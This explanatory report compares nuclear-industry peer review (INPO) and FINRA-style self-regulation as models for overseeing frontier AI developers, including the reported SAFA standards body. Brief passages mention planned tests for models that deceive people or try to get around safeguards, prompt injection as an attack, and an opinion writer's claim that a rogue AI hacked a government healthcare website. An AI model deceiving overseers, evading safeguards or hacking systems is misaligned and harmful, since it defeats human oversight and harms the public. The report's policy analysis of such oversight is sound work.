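# Proposals for a Nuclear-Style Peer-Review Institute among Frontier AI Developers

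## How nuclear operators review one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit body that the companies running America's nuclear power stations set up in 1979 and still fund. It sends teams of experienced operators, many on loan from other companies, into each station to watch how people work, compare what they see with written standards, and tell the company's chief executive what needs to improve. This arrangement, in which operators inspect one another and must respond to the findings, is called peer review. Some writers on AI policy have proposed that the developers of the most capable AI models set up a permanent, industry-owned institute to organise similar reviews, maintain the criteria and follow up on the findings. The proposals differ considerably in how much of INPO they copy.

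### Why the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, blamed the accident on human error combined with equipment and design problems. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which covered his 2010 testimony, reports that he also saw underlying weaknesses in the industry's training, operating standards, emergency response and ability to learn from its own incidents.

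William Lee, INPO's chairman in its first months, spoke in March 1980 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. He said that the utilities "had equated safety with compliance with regulation" and that the accident had taught them otherwise. He added that they now understood how far they depended on one another, both for safety and for nuclear energy's place in the country's power supply (meeting transcript, NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

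John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident came to much the same view. It wanted a stricter regulator, but held that meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety, so the industry should also set and police its own standards. INPO's *Our History* page presents the institute as a response to that advice, which slightly simplifies the sequence. Lee dated the idea to April and May 1979, and the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* already mentions a "recently created" INPO as a body that might run such a programme. INPO was formally founded that December.

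INPO's first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. In March 1980 the institute had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. It now has 22 members, including every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, according to INPO's own chapter, dated January 2025, in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It spends about $110 million a year, mostly from dues that depend on how many sites and reactors a member has, and employs roughly 375 people, including those on loan. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, so members oversee the institute that judges their plants, an arrangement INPO itself calls unusual.

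### A review from start to finish

An American nuclear station hosts a major visit about every two years. The full peer review follows the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) runs WANO's Atlanta centre. Since the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO has moved towards a full review every four years, according to its *Peer Review* page. Midway between full reviews, INPO sends its own team, whose size depends on how well the station has been performing.

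Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant, described how plants prepare for a full review in a 2014 article for Nuclear Engineering International, written after he took part in his first review. About six months ahead, the station sends the reviewers its organisation charts, procedures, testing schedules, analyses of past events and self-assessment. The team leader and a few colleagues pay a preliminary visit. For its midpoint visits, INPO also sends observers ahead of time, preferably during an outage or another busy period.

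*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) that considers INPO as a model for the oil industry, gives the fullest outside account of the timetable. At that time, an INPO inspection took five or six weeks: two of preparation, two on site, one of writing, and perhaps another reviewing the results with INPO's president. INPO has since adjusted the schedule. According to Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019), the team in a trial at that plant spent one week on site and one drafting in Atlanta, then a smaller group returned to check the findings.

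A full review team has historically had 18 to 25 members. In 2011, about a third of an INPO team were permanent inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not work for the utility under review. According to Kovynev, WANO's rules require a reviewer to have at least five years in the industry and a post such as shift manager or head of department. The team leader needs ten years and must have reached the level of plant manager. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025.

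On site, the reviewers mostly observe. They tour the plant, watch jobs being done, interview staff and check documents. They also put operating crews through simulated emergencies and, if the timing allows, observe a start-up, shutdown or refuelling. For each area under review, a counterpart on the plant's staff answers questions, and the team pools its findings every day. Kovynev wrote that reviewers are supposed to act as partners rather than inspectors, though he admitted that nobody who likes their job enjoys having their performance reviewed.

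Reviewers compare what they see with written criteria that describe good practice. INPO and WANO share one set, which covers 15 areas. Some areas are departments, such as maintenance, chemistry or radiological protection. Others span the whole station, such as how it manages its work or learns from incidents. The objectives at the top of each area are very broad. The safety culture objective, as listed in WANO (2024), is "a focused, collective commitment by all nuclear professionals" to putting safety first. More detailed criteria follow, but a station can achieve excellence in an area without meeting every one. Kovynev compared the whole document to a description of an ideal station. Such loose criteria leave much to the reviewers' judgement, which is a large part of the reason for using people who have run plants themselves.

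When practice falls short, the team writes an "area for improvement", which Kovynev describes as a gap between the station's performance and excellence that harms, or could harm, safety or reliability. The write-up must be based on observed facts and address how widespread the problem is, its possible consequences and its probable causes. If, for example, reviewers saw several crews skip a verification step, a useful finding would list the occasions and explain why supervisors had not noticed. Teams also record strengths. INPO posts lessons of wider interest on a members-only website, with the station's name removed.

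INPO also sums up the station's performance in a single number from 1 to 5, where 1 means excellent and 5 means that the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the practice grew out of a 1983 workshop at which INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for each station, and it caught on because managers wanted to know more exactly where they stood. The oil spill commission reported that about 40 per cent of stations held a 1 in 2011, 40 to 50 per cent held a 2, and the rest held a 3 or 4. No station had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

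The team then presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person at an exit meeting. It often adds impressions that it cannot yet document, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it shows up in the plant's performance.

Under the procedure INPO described in 2007, the station has to reply, the utility's response and commitments to specific corrective action become part of the final report, and later teams check whether the action worked. Between visits, INPO analysts each follow the operating data for about six stations and get more involved where they see signs of decline. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, said that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the category that needs the least attention.

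If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never done so. The case that people in the industry remember is Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the company's answers unsatisfactory and kept inspecting the plant and sending letters. The NRC, prompted by the same concerns, ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

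### What stands around the review

INPO relied on four outside supports, and the Peach Bottom case illustrates one of them, a public regulator with legal power. The NRC inspects plants for compliance with federal rules and can close them, so INPO's standards build on a legally enforced minimum.

The second support for peer review is financial. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that covers utilities for damage to their plants and interruptions of supply, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. In 2011 it also required any company that left INPO to show how it would obtain equivalent oversight.

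Chief executives also put pressure on each other. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a yearly conference where INPO's president gathered them in a private room and revealed every site's grade, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

Finally, the reports are confidential. Members may not share them outside their own organisations, because INPO believes that staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly to reviewers. As a result, outsiders can hardly check how strict the reviews are, and most of what the public knows about them comes from INPO or people who work with it. The regulator, the NRC, is better placed to judge than most. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has some stake in that judgement, because he has also cited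 the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for inspecting plants less.

### Peer review and its neighbours

People in AI policy use several words for outside checks on a company, and they are easy to run together.

An audit checks whether a company's records and conduct meet a fixed requirement, as the NRC's compliance inspections do. A peer reviewer compares a plant's practices with those of the best operators, which often go beyond what the law requires, so a plant can satisfy the regulator and still receive several areas for improvement.

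Certification gives a company a yes-or-no result that it can show to others. INPO's plant reviews produce no such certificate, but its accreditation of training programmes comes close. An independent National Nuclear Accrediting Board can accredit a programme, put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The board sits in panels of five, with at most two members from utilities.

In AI, a model evaluation tests the model itself, for instance whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The nuclear counterpart would be testing a valve. Peer reviewers would instead examine the developer's organisation. They would ask whether the developer chose sensible evaluations, who read the results, and whether a bad result could have delayed a release.

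INPO is hardest to distinguish from a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its members and enforces them, usually under a public agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission and can fine them or bar them from the business. INPO also calls itself a self-regulator, with some justification, because its members must act on the recommendations in its two most serious grades of report on industry events. But it has no legal power to punish anyone, so it relies on its members' agreement and on the backing of the regulator, the insurer and the other chief executives.

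### Four positions on checking frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under nuclear-style peer review, experienced staff from one developer would join an institute's permanent reviewers on visits to another, to examine how it tests, secures and releases its models. This is one of four broad positions on who should check these companies. The positions can be combined, since American nuclear stations have both peer review and a public regulator, and many published proposals combine elements of more than one.

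| Position | Who checks the developer | Where the force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-owned peer review | Teams that include experienced staff of other developers | The members' agreement to answer the findings |
| FINRA-style body | A private organisation that writes rules for its members | Penalties, under a public agency's supervision |
| Licensed private verifiers | Private organisations that government authorises to check stated safety outcomes | The government licence and the legal consequences of passing or failing |
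| Public regulator | A government agency | Law |

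## Proposals for operator-owned peer review among AI developers

Few published proposals would have AI developers copy INPO as a whole. Writers who draw on it tend to take one feature, such as its link to the nuclear industry's insurer, and build something else around it. They agree that AI companies should oversee one another in an organised way, alongside whatever governments do.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make the general case that AI companies have expertise and resources that could reduce new risks, and that voluntary initiatives can put these to use without overburdening the companies. They studied aviation and nuclear power because safety is paramount in both and groups of companies have done much to improve it. They drew four lessons from each industry using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics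 and case histories, then made five recommendations to AI industry groups and two to national regulators.

Voluntary initiatives cover much more than peer review. They include exchanging incident reports and publishing joint guidance, even when developers don't visit each other's sites. Simpson and colleagues discuss two groups by name, neither of which began as a review body. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association through which several developers share safety work. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was a government project with more than 200 members at its launch in 2024, most of which have never trained a frontier model.

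### Why competitors might review one another

After Three Mile Island, utilities recognised that an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public and the government against them all. The well-known phrase for this dependence, "hostages of each other", comes from the title of Joseph Rees's 1996 history of INPO. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks a serious AI accident could provoke the same reaction against all AI developers, and concludes that developers need some way to police each other or share information.

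Trout also argues that peer review would help even if every company meant well. When several developers decide separately whether a powerful model is safe, the most optimistic one can release it whatever the others think. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent. Reviewers from other companies would give each developer a second opinion before it acted on a mistake.

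*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article in Live Science, also calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another. In the article, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational failures at the University of Bath, presents the nuclear industry as a blueprint. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential, but thinks the more immediate question is whether companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj also says that a rogue AI hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and warns that a later failure could shut down a power grid or a city's water supply.

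Bhardwaj argues that one AI company's recklessness may push others to follow, and that they may take a dangerous release without proper safeguards as permission to do the same. The hostage comparison is therefore slightly inexact, because a badly run reactor damaged other utilities' reputations but didn't tempt them to run their own reactors badly. Peer review might also reduce this pressure among AI developers, because they would have better grounds for believing that their rivals were not cutting corners.

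### What practitioners would add

The simplest argument for using reviewers from the industry is that they know the work. Trout writes that virtually all the relevant expertise is in AI companies, with little in government or among insurers. That is probably too strong, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models itself. But testing a model reveals little about how its developer makes decisions. Someone who has managed a release at another developer would have a good idea of which checks people skip when a deadline is close, and would know whom to ask about them.

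Speed is another attraction. Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough early on to write good rules, and the technology is hard to change by the time they do. Trout argues that private oversight can adjust its requirements as people learn more about the risks. An institute could rewrite its review criteria after an incident without waiting for a legislature, but it could also relax them just as quickly if its members found them expensive.

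The claim that companies would speak more freely to peers is harder to support. INPO relies on confidentiality to keep staff frank. Trout makes the related point that mutual insurers, which their customers own, tend to know more about those customers than other insurers do, and that the customers put pressure on each other. But American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, whereas a visiting AI engineer would usually come from a direct competitor. Staff may find it easier to admit a weakness to someone who has had the same problem, unless that person's employer could profit from knowing.

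Companies with a shared reputation may also protect it by keeping problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them into an abrupt settlement. Trout presents this as an example of the industry policing itself, but it looks at least as much like the industry hiding its problems.

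There is some contrary evidence. Citing Rees, Trout writes that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. This probably refers to Peach Bottom. If so, INPO's toughest known intervention depended on breaking the confidentiality it normally defends and on having a regulator to inform.

### Trout's plan for an insurer owned by the developers

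Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents. The company did not fund the research, but it could gain if insurers had a larger role in AI safety. The paper is about when insurance makes an industry safer. The main worry is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Insurance can still reduce harm if insurers more than offset this by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, or refusing to cover them.

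Trout thinks this works best for catastrophic accidents, partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss would be only $100 million, because it would be bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. A precaution that halved the chance of the accident would save society $500 million on average and save the developer $50 million. If the precaution cost $60 million, a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

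aashishreddy, a Substack essayist who also compares frontier AI with nuclear power, goes further, arguing that once a firm's liabilities exceed what it can pay, extra spending on safety does nothing to lower its expected costs. As the example shows, that isn't quite right, because the firm still has its own assets to protect. But its incentive is far too weak. The problem is smaller for a company as rich as Google.

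Trout's precedent is the pairing of INPO with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer. According to Trout, a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, which is a closer link than the oil spill commission suggested in 2011. INPO relied mostly on peer pressure before it was linked to NEIL.

Sceptics can reply that insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an investor-owned insurer, already covered operators' liability to the public at the time. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at solving problems that need the whole industry to act. The evidence for that is thin, because INPO and NEIL both began after the accident, when the industry also faced a backlash from regulators. It is therefore hard to know how much of the later improvement came from the insurer's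 form of ownership. The paper also describes ANI as an attentive insurer, with nuclear engineers on its staff and premiums that depend on inspections.

Trout recommends a law requiring the few AI developers at the very frontier to insure against named catastrophes, which could include the failure of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each policy would have to cover about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because a captive would do little to correct the parent's misjudgements. The insurer would also need a high financial-strength rating, so that it could resist pressure to charge too little.

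The ordinary insurance market probably could not meet these terms. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the amount insured, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At the same rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million.

Governments could use that gap to push developers into forming a mutual, which would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members. If the developers failed to agree, the government could require insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which several insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. Trout expects such a pool to charge more and probably to do less to prevent accidents, but considers it a good second choice.

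Much depends on how the law is written. Trout also describes a bad version, which would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete on price and learn about the risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, and nobody would have much reason to build an organisation devoted to catastrophes.

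In the better version, the mutual would become the industry's self-regulatory body as well as its insurer. Developers would vote on its board, which would give competitors some say over each other's behaviour. They might also lend it engineers, as utilities lend staff to INPO. The mutual could refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they insist on multi-factor authentication. Trout's example for AI is protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

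INPO and NEIL are separate organisations, whereas Trout would have one body both review the developers and insure them. An engineer might then hesitate to tell a reviewer about a problem that could raise the company's premium.

Trout also concedes that pricing the risk will be difficult. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work on cyber insurance the paper discusses, argue that insurers would struggle to tell one developer's risk from another's. Trout replies that even premiums based on crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sectors that use its products, would discourage developers from deploying too much too fast. That seems fair, but a premium based on size doesn't reward a careful developer over a careless one of the same size. Knowledgeable reviewers on site are one of the few ways an insurer could tell the two apart.

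### How the plan compares with INPO

The table compares INPO with both forms of Trout's plan. "Left open" marks the points that the plan does not settle.

| | INPO | Developers' mutual | Joint underwriting association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nuclear utilities | The insured AI developers | A pool of insurance companies |
| Members | All companies licensed to run or build commercial nuclear plants in the US | The few developers at the very frontier | Insurers, with the same developers as customers |
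| What reviewers inspect | How people run each station | Catastrophic risks; the balance between models, security and organisation is left open | Catastrophic risks; the balance is left open |
| Who reviews | Permanent staff, staff on loan and visiting peers | The insurer's specialists, perhaps with engineers on loan from developers | The insurer's specialists |
| Who sees the result | The company, with grades also going to other chief executives and the insurer | Left open | Left open |
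| Sanction | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | Higher premiums or loss of cover | Higher premiums or loss of cover |
| Tie to government | A regulator that can close plants | A law requiring insurance | A law requiring insurance, and pressure on insurers to provide it |

The joint underwriting association would not be peer review, because the developers would not own it and might not supply any reviewers. The mutual comes closer, but the plan covers who would pay for a catastrophe in much more detail than what a reviewer would do at an AI company. The plan includes no review criteria, timetable for visits or procedure for following up findings.

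Several other publications borrow from nuclear power without proposing peer review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how researchers use the comparison, describes work on domestic safety that draws on nuclear regulation, liability law and incident reporting. One suggestion is to require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds.

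RAND, a policy research organisation, studied seven American security compliance regimes, including ones from the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, to find ways of protecting frontier AI. It notes that self-regulation may be inadequate because of competitive pressure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites Kovynev's account of a WANO review, but it is about third-party reviews, which need not involve staff from rival developers. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed a standards body. That body has more in common with FINRA than with a nuclear-style peer-review institute.

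### A reconstruction of the fullest institute

No single author proposes the design below. Its ownership, membership and insurance arrangements come mostly from Trout, and its review process is based on INPO's practice. Where neither source covers a point, the text either notes the gap or suggests an answer.

The frontier developers would own and fund a non-profit institute. A law would require them to insure against catastrophes, and their mutual insurer would cover only members of the institute, as NEIL does with INPO. Membership would then be nearly compulsory, though the institute would have no legal power of its own. Keeping the institute separate from the insurer would depart from Trout's plan, but it would give engineers a little more reason to be frank.

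An AI institute could start small, as INPO did. It would have far fewer companies to visit than INPO, but also far fewer to borrow reviewers from. If it had five members and barred reviewers from inspecting their own employer, every loaned reviewer would come from one of four competitors. The institute would probably need a larger share of permanent staff on its review teams than INPO used.

Before a visit, the developer would send its safety policies, test results, incident records and an account of recent release decisions. The team would then choose one release and trace how the company handled it, including who picked the safety tests, when the results arrived, and whether anyone with the power to delay the launch read them. Reviewers would interview the people involved and watch current work. They could also run a drill, like the simulated emergencies nuclear crews face, in which staff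 learn two days before a launch that the model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

Suppose the team found that in three of the last five releases, test results reached senior managers only after the company had announced a launch date. A useful finding would identify the releases, explain why the results came late and describe what might have happened if the results had been bad. The developer's reply and the follow-up would work as they do at INPO.

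INPO's interval of about two years between visits looks too long for AI, since a developer can release several models in that time. The institute could visit more often or tie some reviews to major releases. Early reviews might concentrate on how a developer reports incidents and approves launches, because these processes are less commercially sensitive than its security arrangements or unpublished training methods.

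Reports and grades would go to chief executives, as they do at INPO. The insurer could receive the grade and the list of unfinished corrections, but not the interview notes. Suspension would also be the last resort, as at INPO, but a suspended developer would lose its insurance and could not legally operate as a frontier developer without it.

A public authority would still have to enforce the insurance law and act when the institute could not. Trout cites the argument that the constant threat of tougher regulation helps keep self-regulation working in nuclear power. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that voluntary measures in AI will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. American AI developers have no regulator equivalent to the NRC, so lawmakers would have to decide which agency the institute should call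 when a member refused to fix a dangerous problem.

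## Proposals for a standards body on the FINRA model

The industry plan that is furthest along is for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, rather than on nuclear power's INPO. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. FINRA mainly makes firms obey rules, while INPO mainly judges how well people run a plant.

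### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. Brokerage firms have to join. It writes and enforces their rules, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is important because FINRA's rules bind its members with the force of law, and under American constitutional doctrine a private body's rules can't have that force until the government approves them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them, though it rarely edits them.

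Enforcement in finance consists mostly of examinations, in which staff check whether a firm has followed the rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that critics, including a former head of enforcement at FINRA, consider its fines too low to worry the largest brokerages.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with any member firm. INPO's board has no public members.

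Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas, who proposed one for AI in April 2026, argues that they suit fast-moving technical fields because industry experts can write rules faster than a federal agency. These bodies can also pay market salaries, roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same freedoms, but points out that it never has.

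### What Hassabis proposed

In June 2026, Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) modeled on FINRA. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it.

The idea attracted much more attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made his own case for it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that companies and countries are racing so intensely that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. Frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity, and he thinks biological and nuclear dangers may follow soon. Since even experts disagree about what comes next, he wants a testing system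 that can change as quickly as the models do.

Hassabis was also responding to events in June, when the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its most powerful models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to partners vetted by the government. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in the Axios interview *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, and said he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

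Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and highly paid specialists. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that independents would hold a majority, though that detail isn't in his essay.

The standards body would first choose benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body would then work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Other tests would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

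At first, the body would develop these tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about once a quarter.

Developers would start by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. That wording sets no minimum, so a developer could apparently comply by sharing a model three days before launch. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

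The essay covers how developers run themselves in much less detail. Frontier Labs would "be encouraged" to publish technical details of their models, protect their own networks, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Hassabis doesn't explain who would check whether they did so or how. An INPO reviewer would spend most of a visit on these matters.

### Who supported it

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, as did Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Kahn also lists the heads of the technology companies Block and Box among its supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, without committing to join. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market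 legal group, counts Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who favour a FINRA for AI.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who leads a non-profit safety laboratory, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent audits to check whether companies met the standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already gone further, asking for a federal agency that could block unsafe models.

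### The White House draft

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order did not create a self-regulatory organisation.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a body much like the one he wanted. According to the version in Claims Journal (2026), which relied on anonymous sources, Bessent had helped draw up the plan and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The body would report to the SEC, and both AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set the standards. The sources left open who would pay for it, what it would test and how the SEC would oversee AI companies. On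 the record, a White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals.

The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor. Kahn explains it by calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. This overlooks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises such a body for the electricity grid. Thomas credits the SEC with unmatched experience of the model but notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to assess cyber and biological threats. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

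By September the plan had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia (李佳), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, but they don't corroborate each other, because the two writers were retelling the same anonymously sourced article. Li adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

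### SAFA: confirmed facts and anonymous reports

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* had reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

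Nearly everything else comes from anonymous sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's article says its publisher had not independently verified the report.

According to Li, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn each developer's existing safety pledges into specific standards of practice and decide who is qualified to work as an independent auditor. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), adds that these auditors would examine the laboratories as well as their models.

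The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job and wanted SAFA to add further tests, which would require deciding how the two divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided, including how soon SAFA's standards would apply to Meta and open-source developers. Nobody had explained what SAFA could do to a developer that broke its rules.

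The group was also considering possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy in the Biden White House. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Li cautions that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list.

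These accounts date from the last week of September 2026, when SAFA was still a plan, and it is unclear how far the companies have got since then. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by founding another organisation.

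### FINRA without the SEC

Reporters describe SAFA as modeled on FINRA, but without a public supervisor it would lack much of what makes FINRA work. No law would require a developer to join SAFA or obey its rules. A member that disliked a decision could leave, unless a contract, an insurer or a large customer made leaving expensive. In that respect SAFA would be more like INPO, except that INPO is backed by the NRC and an insurer.

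A supervisor also gives a self-regulatory body a reason to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that an unsupervised body serves its members best by writing one adequate set of rules and then stopping. Thomas proposes letting the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's version is inadequate. SAFA's founders would face no such threat, although fear of a harsher law might have some of the same effect.

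Access to the models would be another weak point. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that AI companies currently let outside evaluators in at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. It proposes multi-year agreements that tie the funding a company provides to the access it gives, including to models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. SAFA's members could sign such agreements without waiting for Congress.

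The government could also strengthen SAFA without passing a law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to developers that meet SAFA's standards, once CAISI has approved those standards. This would matter most to companies that want government contracts.

### How FINRA's work differs from INPO's

The table compares what the three bodies do. The SAFA column relies on the reports from September 2026.

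| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary in law, with pressure from the insurer | Undecided |
| Measure of performance | Binding rules | Written criteria for good practice | Standards based on developers' pledges |
| Who checks | Its own examiners | Permanent staff, staff on loan and visiting peers | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps SAFA too |
| What they look for | Broken rules | Gaps between current practice and excellence | Dangerous capabilities in models; how auditors would judge laboratories is unclear |
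| Response to a bad result | Fines or expulsion | Corrective action, a poor grade, pressure from other chief executives | Undecided |
| Public authority behind it | SEC | NRC | None planned |

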